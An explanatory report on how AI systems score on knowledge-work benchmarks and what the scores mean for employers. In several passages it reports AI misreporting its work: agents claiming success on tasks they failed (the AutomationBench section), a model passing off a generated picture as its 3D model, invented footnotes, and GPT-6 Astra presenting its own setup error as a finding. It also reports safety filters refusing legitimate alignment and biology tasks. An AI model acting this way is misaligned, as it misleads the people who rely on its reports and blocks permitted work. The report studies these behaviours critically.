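A company can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble those in a benchmark without copying any of them, which an article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares to cramming for an exam. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that researchers are much better at raising scores than at choosing which scores are worth raising. This kind of training may well produce real skill. A model trained on ten thousand varied invoices will probably get better at handling invoices. But it is doubtful whether its benchmark score predicts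 how well it will do work that the developer had no reason to train it on.

### Knowing when not to answer

Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive in *AA-Omniscience*, a test they built at Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The model can't search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident.

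A grading model sorts the replies into *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. The main score is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. A model that has a chance *q* of being right gains on average from answering only if *q* − (1 − *q*) is above zero, which means that *q* must exceed one half. Many offices would set the bar higher. If a wrong figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stay silent unless it is at least 90% sure.

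The hallucination rate measures guessing separately. It is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% on the current version, which has 3,000 questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, Artificial Analysis reported 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). When Gemini lacks the answer, it nearly always says so or gives a partial one. GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same instruction to abstain, gives a wrong answer more often than not.

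The 59% is a share of the questions that a model didn't get right, not of the answers it gave. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest main score, gets 79% of the questions right and has a main score of 67, so it must answer about 12% of them incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, yet only about one in eight of the answers it attempts is wrong. A model with a low hallucination rate can still give mostly wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues praised Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model of 2025, for a rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. A user deciding whether to believe a model's answer therefore needs to know both its hallucination rate and the share of questions it gets right.

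Models' knowledge has improved a great deal since the 2025 study, in which only three of the 36 models scored above zero and the best got 4.8. Their tendency to guess has not fallen as steadily. In its September review of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen to 51%, from 92% for the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than Fable 5 but a higher guessing rate, 72.6% against 63.6%. These figures come from the older question set, so they can't be compared directly with the 59%. Guessing seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model, and a developer that made it a priority could probably reduce guessing sooner than it could teach the model the missing facts.

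An agent with a search tool will make fewer such errors than these figures suggest, since it can look up a date it doesn't know, but it still has to notice that it doesn't know the date. Jackson and colleagues add that searching well requires knowledge, because an agent that misreads an acronym will search for the wrong thing.

### Long documents and other languages

Early language models were clearly weak at reading long documents, but simple versions of the problem are now nearly solved. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to its methods, lists the firm's test on documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens as a legacy evaluation, alongside MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

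Models still do poorly on harder versions of these tests. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, and the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or an exclusion clause. A model passes a task only if its answer satisfies every criterion, and tasks have nearly thirteen criteria on average. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 33.2%. This is better than it sounds, because if a model met each criterion independently with the same probability, passing 33% of tasks with thirteen criteria would correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria. That may be good enough for a summary for a colleague, but an insurer that overlooks one exclusion can pay a claim it doesn't owe.

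Most of these tests, and most of the Artificial Analysis index, are in English. Translation can give away the answer to a question. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" feminine, so the pronoun in Levesque's schema shows which one it refers to. Translated questions can also still depend on knowledge of another culture. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that 28% of a sample of MMLU questions depended on knowledge of a particular culture, and that about 85% of those requiring geographical knowledge concerned North America or Europe. A translated MMLU therefore still tests, to a fair extent, what a model knows about America. When OpenAI had professional translators prepare MMLU in fourteen languages in 2024, its o1 model scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a model's English score may not show how well it would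 handle an employer's correspondence in Yoruba.

### From a test score to a job

A high score is good evidence that a model won't fail at a job for lack of the tested knowledge. Few laboratory assistants could get 96% on GPQA Diamond. The evidence is weaker for any one speciality, since an average over many subjects can hide a low score in one of them. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three companies led in the six fields they tested, so a law firm and a hospital might sensibly choose different models.

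The questions are much tidier than real work. Each must have one right answer so that it can be marked, so writers remove any ambiguity. A draft question for AA-Omniscience, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, fit several cases, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A law firm partner is quite likely to ask the draft version, and a good junior would ask which jurisdiction she meant or work it out from the file. No benchmark with a fixed answer key gives credit for resolving ambiguity in this way. Tests that grade whole pieces of work, such as GDPval, are closer to real work, but they also supply most of the context.

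Scores also matter to employers because of the time spent checking a model's work. Suppose a research memorandum needs fifty facts, and each of two models gets forty right, but one leaves the other ten blank while the second fills them in with plausible inventions. Their accuracy is the same, but the first model's user can look up the ten missing facts and spot-check the rest, while the second model's user has to verify all fifty because the inventions look like facts.

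## Comparing AI deliverables with professionals' work

Unlike an exam question, a price quotation or a bathroom design has no single right answer, so researchers can grade an AI system's version by asking people whether it is as good as a professional's. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use this method, and their first results seemed to contradict each other. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the best model matched or beat the professional nearly half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, the best agent did so on one project in forty.

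### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. They then chose 44 mostly digital occupations, five from nearly every sector. These include lawyers, software developers, concierges and audio technicians.

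Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote about 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the finished work the professional produced. One task, for an audio technician, is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, include numbered lists of inputs and outputs, and place the drummer's monitor at about ten o'clock from the drummer. Other tasks require a quotation for medical equipment or an email that answers a question about a government savings plan.

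The scores in the 2025 paper come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. This takes over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. By default, Epoch AI charts a stricter measure that counts only wins.

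Because the win-or-tie rate counts ties in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. If 14% of comparisons between two equally good professionals ended in a tie, each would win 43% and score 57%.

The grading was only partly blind because the writing sometimes hinted at which model had produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts also often disagreed. When two of them graded the same output, their average agreement was 71%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Picking winners at random would give 50%. Random disagreements largely cancel out over nearly 2,000 comparisons per model, but a shared bias, such as a preference for attractive slides, would not.

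### GDPval scores since 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 paper, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. A rival's win makes it less likely that OpenAI biased the test towards its own models. Claude was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Layout counted for a lot because PDF, Excel and "other" files made up over 80% of the deliverables, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The models lagged far behind the professionals on plain text, where formatting could not help.

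Some of the outputs that lost to a professional's work were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing outputs. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% for catastrophic faults such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. In the rest, nearly half, they judged the work usable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and at most about 18% of all its outputs (29% of 61%) were unfit for use.

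Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of such tests for Epoch AI. Graders preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, called 14% ties, and preferred the professional's work in the other 26%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, so a difference of two or three points probably means little.

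The April scores appear to be the latest official win-or-tie rates. OpenAI's July launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), instead lists AI judges' ratings on GDPval's public tasks, and the professional benchmarks on its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include GDPval.

GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% does not mean that it could do 85% of the work in these occupations. The public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, and they leave out work that requires talking to colleagues, using proprietary software or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. The requests are unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse in a separate experiment in which the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where in the files to find a figure. Newer models may also have an advantage that the professionals lacked. Brand and Burnham found that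 about 5% of the tasks are set on a date that has now passed. One task is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### What the savings depend on

A professional who uses a model still has to review its output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that, on average, a public task takes 404 minutes by hand, worth $361 at median wages, and reviewing a model's output takes 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes and cost less than a dollar. The table gives their estimates of how many times faster the work gets done with each OpenAI model.

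| Model | Win rate | Model alone, unchecked | One try, then by hand if necessary | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

When the time spent checking the work is included, GPT-5's speed-up falls from ninetyfold to 12%, and using GPT-4o takes longer than doing the work without it. GPT-5 reduces costs slightly more than time, making the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

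The column for one try uses the formula for a single attempt given earlier, with time in place of money. For repeated tries, suppose that each attempt is good enough with probability *w*. The professional then needs 1/*w* attempts on average, and the expected time is

(*M* + *R*) / *w*,

where *M* is the model's time and *R* the review time. For GPT-5 this comes to about 291 minutes. The formula treats each failure as bad luck. If a model fails the same task every time, perhaps because it can't handle the file format, every further try only adds another review, and the true saving is smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues mention an effect in the opposite direction, which is that people improve their requests after a failed attempt and review the next one faster.

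Several other assumptions affect the result. The professionals reported their own working times, although reviewers checked them. Median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. The calculation leaves out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a professional's work, which makes the model look worse than it should, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better. It also includes the time for the professional to redo every losing output from scratch, although experts considered many of these outputs usable.

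Better models save more, but the need to review their output limits the savings. If GPT-5.5 produces acceptable work 84.9% of the time and is as fast as GPT-5, a professional who tries it once per task would work about 2.3 times as fast as without it. Even with a model that never failed, the professional would work only about 3.6 times as fast if somebody still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output. To save more than that, a firm has to check less or find a cheaper checker.

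### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's professionals wrote their tasks for the test, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that people had already done, mostly for paying clients. The researchers bought 550 past projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, added a few from elsewhere, and kept 240 after review. Each consists of a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music, games and data dashboards. On average a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

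The researchers excluded content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects. This made the test harder, and the scores are therefore weak evidence of how well AI does that kind of freelance work. Excluding projects that require teamwork or contact with the client probably made the test easier.

Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and give it one of three grades:

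1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3 by majority vote of three evaluators. The evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on average, much less than GDPval's graders, because most of the AI work had obvious faults. They did not penalize a minor flaw in the AI's work if the freelancer's had a similar one.

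Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because they rejected almost all the AI work. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every AI deliverable that had passed and 50 random comparisons, and found no wrongly rejected work among the 50.

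In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheap projects. Successes across all the agents included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

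In February 2026, the best score was still only 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects, and the margin of error on its score is between four and five percentage points either way. Its lead is too large to be chance. The other two models are only five projects apart, too few to show which is better.

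Some of the rise since 2025 came from giving agents more resources. Agents in the original desktop set-up had one hour by default and could spend up to $30 per project. In July, each had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% with the same time, software and criticism, so most of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model, though the larger budget may have helped.

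The budget affects the second threshold, cost. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. It probably spent less, because the Center chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also gives 15.8% for Fable 5. Developers have released stronger models since July, so an agent could probably achieve a higher rate today. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

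### A bathroom and an apartment

One of the Index's public projects is the redesign of an apartment, which took a freelancer 22 hours. The client supplies a scanned official floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some additional measurements. The brief asks for:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three rendered views, a sheet of materials and the 3D model behind the pictures;
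- six furniture layouts, with the main dimensions in feet and inches;
- detailed plans for one of those layouts, showing lights, sockets, floor finishes and the installation of the toilet;
- a clean redrawing of the original floor plan, to scale.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and not from the 3D model it was supposed to show. The model was a malformed block without textures, so a client could not use it to see the opposite wall, and a builder could not take measurements from it. A client who saw only the picture might well have approved the work and discovered the problem once the builder arrived.

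Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that its work would not pass as finished either. Fable 5 also came close on another project, which was to redraw an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Such faults are harder to spot than a video that stops after eight seconds, so checking may take longer as the work improves.

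### Why the scores were so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, the Index and APEX-Agents, a test of finance, consulting and law. The best scores at the time were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Animations, 3D models, designs and audio |
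| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best later score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Most of the gap is probably due to the different kinds of work being tested. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well. The Index requires work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so most of it is design, video, 3D modelling and sound. Models were generally weaker at these than at text. An agent can check a memo by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to watch it and notice errors such as an earbud passing through the wall of its case.

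Brand and Burnham also cite project length as a reason for the difference. On GDPval, win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. But on the Index, the July models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so length alone can't explain much of the difference.

Tasks taken from real projects contain many fiddly requirements that someone inventing a test might not think of, such as converting a metric plan into a layout in feet and inches. But both benchmarks supply all the necessary information at the start and allow no questions. This is closer to the situation of a freelancer, who often gets little more than a brief, than to that of an employee whose task depends on last month's meetings.

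Poor tools held the agents back too. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that some of them used. Others had to make videos with a separate video generator, which often garbled on-screen text. But better tools alone were evidently not enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the researchers had installed more software and extended the time limit.

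Neither score measures the share of all knowledge work that AI can automate. An insurance administrator's output is much more like the deliverables in GDPval, and an architect's is more like those in the Index, but both also do much work that neither benchmark includes. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still have jobs even if AI scored very high, but would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

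### When a machine does the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work. The Center for AI Safety tested whether such a judge could replace the Index's human evaluators. Its judge was an agent that opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set a threshold so that the judge's overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then applied the same threshold to two models that had not been used to set it.

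| Model | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high as people did, and Opus 4.8 more than twice as high. But its ranking of the models was close to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A judge does not have to be bad to make an error of this size. Let *p* be the true share of acceptable work, *f* the share of unacceptable work that the judge accepts and *g* the share of acceptable work that it rejects. The measured rate is

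*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 6.25% of the deliverables are acceptable (*p*) and the judge rejects none of those, it has to accept only about 12% of the bad ones (*f*) to produce a score of 17.9%. The judge could be right about 88% of the bad deliverables and still almost triple the score, because about 94% of the deliverables are bad. If half the work were acceptable and the judge wrongly accepted 12% of the bad work and wrongly rejected 12% of the good, the errors would cancel and the measured rate would be correct.

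The setting that worked for the earlier models failed for the new ones, probably because the new models' faults were less visible. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and operating the software for this is one of the things agents do worst. The Center concludes that AI judges share the weaknesses of the agents they grade.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with one another (71%). But average agreement does not show whether the disagreements are biased in one direction. The grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less with people when the work came from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models often favour their own answers. They do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

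The newest GDPval results are in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which ranks models with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of head-to-head contests into points. A panel of AI judges decides the contests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best. The ratings compare models with each other and don't measure how often any of them matches a professional.

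An earlier version did have a human reference point of about 1,000, according to the wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru. GPT-5.5 scored 1,494 in that version. On the usual Elo scale, that score would mean it beat the professional about 94% of the time, whereas OpenAI reported 84.9% with ties included. Differences in scaffold may explain some of the gap, and a wiki is weak evidence for the reference point, but the AI judges again seem to have graded more generously.

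Machine-graded scores are therefore useful for following progress and for choosing between models whose scores clearly differ. They are poor evidence of what share of work a firm could hand over to AI, unless people have recently checked the judge's grading on work of the same quality. On the Index, people could re-examine only the work that the judge accepts, which for GPT-5.5 would mean about 43 deliverables instead of 240. This would remove the false acceptances but would not recover good work that the judge had wrongly rejected.

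The same arithmetic applies to a firm that tries to save the 109 minutes of review by having one model check another's work. Suppose the checker accepts all good work and 12% of bad work. If 85% of the first model's work is acceptable, only about 2% of what passes will be bad. If 6% is acceptable, as was the case for GPT-5.5 on the Index, about two-thirds of what passes will be bad. Automatic checking therefore helps most when the first model is already reliable, and even then the 2% figure holds only if the remaining faults are no harder to detect than those the checker was tested on.

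## Tests of longer and less tidy office work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a system everything it needs at the start. An office worker often has to find the right file, notice that it is out of date, and work out what the person asking actually wants. Several tests from 2026 include some of these difficulties. Scores on them range from under 1% to more than 80%, partly because the tests define success differently.

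### A sales request with traps in it

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built AutomationBench to test whether agents can carry an office task through several applications without help. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task, in which a colleague writes that the Meridian Corp deal has closed and asks the agent to mark it as won and tell the right team. The simulated company has three customers with nearly the same name. Its spreadsheets contain two exchange rates and two classifications of the customer, and only the newer entries are right. The rule about whom to tell is in an email that the request doesn't mention. That rule also requires the agent to message the support team if the customer has a serious open complaint, and there is one under the parent company's name.

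The agent can search and change records but can't ask questions. When it stops, a program checks six things: that the right deal is marked as won, that two teams received the correct details, and that three other teams received nothing. The last three checks stop an agent from passing by emailing everybody. The agent fails if any of the six checks fails, whatever it says about its own work.

Agents' own reports of success are unreliable. In one analysis, Zapier found that GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of the tasks it failed, a Claude Opus model in 72%, and a Gemini model in 91%. If an agent completed half its tasks and reported success on all of those and on 84% of the rest, only about 54% of its reports of success would be true, and an employer who trusted them would miss most of the failures.

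The best scores in late 2026 ranged from 43% in human resources and 46% in customer support to 68% in marketing and operations. No single system achieved all of these scores, which come from different models at different settings. The agents also send commands directly to the applications, so they never have to find a button on a screen, a skill that OSWorld 2.0 tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

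### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which recruits professionals to write training and test material for AI developers, based APEX-Agents on three well-paid kinds of office work: investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the tasks would take a professional several hours and require agents to use more than one of Google's office applications. A consulting task might involve finding a client's costs in a spreadsheet, correcting them using a later email and putting the corrected figures into a presentation.

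The best score was about 30% in February 2026. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points.

The September scores come from version 1.1 of the test, which may not have the same tasks as the version used in February. Scores could rise without any model improving if the revision removed faulty tasks, or fall if it added harder ones. Running one of February's models on version 1.1 would show how much the change matters. Without that, it is safer to compare models within the September table, where Opus 5.5 is nearly eight points ahead of Opus 5, although their margins of error add up to ten points. Much of the rise since February is probably real, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index roughly quadrupled between February and July, but the 30% and 75% scores are not a sound basis for calculating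 a rate of progress.

Anyone can download the version 1.1 tasks, so models may have been trained on them. Mercor has evidence of how much scores on an established public test can overstate models' abilities. It added 100 tasks to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Five models scored between 83% and 89% on the original and between 47% and 73% on the extended version, with Opus 5.5 dropping 28 points. The new tasks may simply be harder, but even then the original scores did not show large differences that existed between the models.

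### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, created Agents' Last Exam because they think flaws in the tests largely explain the gap between AI's test scores and its economic effects. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though 323 were awaiting a final check when the paper appeared. The agent works on a virtual computer with the programs a professional would use.

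The exam's rules exclude small tasks such as "apply a color filter", but would allow moving a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. They would also exclude a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing definite to check. Reproducing an existing game is acceptable, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. Many office requests are more like the rejected game, because the person asking has only a rough idea of what would be good. The exam therefore tests long and complicated work better than work with an unclear goal.

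The paper's strongest combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored below 50% on the easiest tier of tasks and under 10% on the hardest. It had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typed commands. Across the mainstream combinations, the average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so today's agents would probably do better.

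A full pass rate is much stricter than a mean score. The exam's software scores each piece of work between 0 and 1, so an agent that scored 0.8 on every task would have a mean score of 80% and a full pass rate of zero. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 615 questions from business school cases, using an AI judge and checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but it covered every point on the checklist for only 49.6% of the questions.

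Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often the fairer measure for open-ended questions, because many instructors would accept a good analysis that misses a point. That seems right for a seminar, but a client paying for a valuation has less reason to accept one that ignores the exchange rate. The omissions also differ between models, since fewer than 7% of the questions were failed by all three tested.

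### GDPx and the choice of difficult work

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, built its own test because it disagreed with how other tests choose tasks. GDPval selects fields by their share of GDP, and Agents' Last Exam starts from the government's list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake because many tasks already don't justify the price of the strongest models. They say a test meant to track those models should cover the work where extra ability is worth most.

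SemiAnalysis' launch page, *GDPx*, lists 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. Fourteen specialised companies supplied them. When the test came out on November 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Some failures are refusals, because safety filters sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes those fields.

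GDPx deliberately excludes government and real estate, so a score of 19% on chip design and trading problems is weak evidence about how soon an agent could handle a housing office's correspondence.

### What automatic tests leave unchecked

A benchmark's scores may reflect how hard its tasks are or how loosely it checks the work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) compared what a task requires with what its score depends on. They examined all 25 public tasks in the "Integration" part of APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition. In 13 of them, an agent could alter content from the source data and still pass every test.

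In one of these tasks, the agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place. None compares the file with the original list, so an agent could upload invented users and pass. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that altered the data. All three passed the original tests but failed after the researchers added one line to compare the rows.

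The audit found that such errors could pass, but it didn't find that agents had made them. It therefore doesn't estimate how much too high the APEX-SWE scores are, and it doesn't cover APEX-Agents. The finding is still worrying, because automatic checking should work best on software. A program can compare two lists of users exactly, but no simple program can tell whether a legal memo has misdescribed a contract.

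Hua and colleagues separate this kind of gap from work outside a benchmark's stated scope. The upload test is flawed because it required the agent to upload that particular list but didn't check the list. GDPval, by contrast, includes a grant review but not the sign-off and filing that would follow it in a real office. Its score is still valid for the review, but an employer who wants to hand over the whole process needs separate evidence about the sign-off and filing.

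### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Another way to test agents is to give them work that an organisation needs, and have the people who normally do it decide whether they would use the result. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in February 2026 with three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, then estimated when an AI would succeed on the first try. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he argues that most benchmarks cover only tidy tasks because researchers want to grade them quickly and automatically.

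| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that Ho would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
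| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter | The main text reached the newsletter, but the footnotes were inventions | Mid-2028 |

He gave each a chance of 10% or less by the end of 2026. The last task, the dullest of the three, takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy and paste the whole article. ChatGPT's browser agent could, but it then made up footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

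The article failed less dramatically. Ho wrote around forty comments over two rounds, and Claude added the missing graphs and links. But other errors appeared, the prose was still stilted, and fixing the article looked like more work than writing a new one.

Ho expects to spend his time on whatever AI still does badly, so he didn't conclude that he would be out of work by 2029. If AI learns to prepare better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the difficult part will be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. His trial covered only three tasks, which he chose and judged himself, and another user might have got better results from the same models.

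Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and the design of research projects. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. These conditions are harsher than those most new employees face, since employees can ask a colleague, but they are the right ones for testing automation.

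In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement or on picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics, yet it put so much information into one chart that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a simple chart for the same task.

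A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index was a poor guide to which would do Epoch's work better. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

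### A setup error reported as a finding

One of the October tasks included a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. Astra set their token budget too low. This budget limits how much text a model may produce, including its working, and in 22% of the runs the model reached the limit before giving an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

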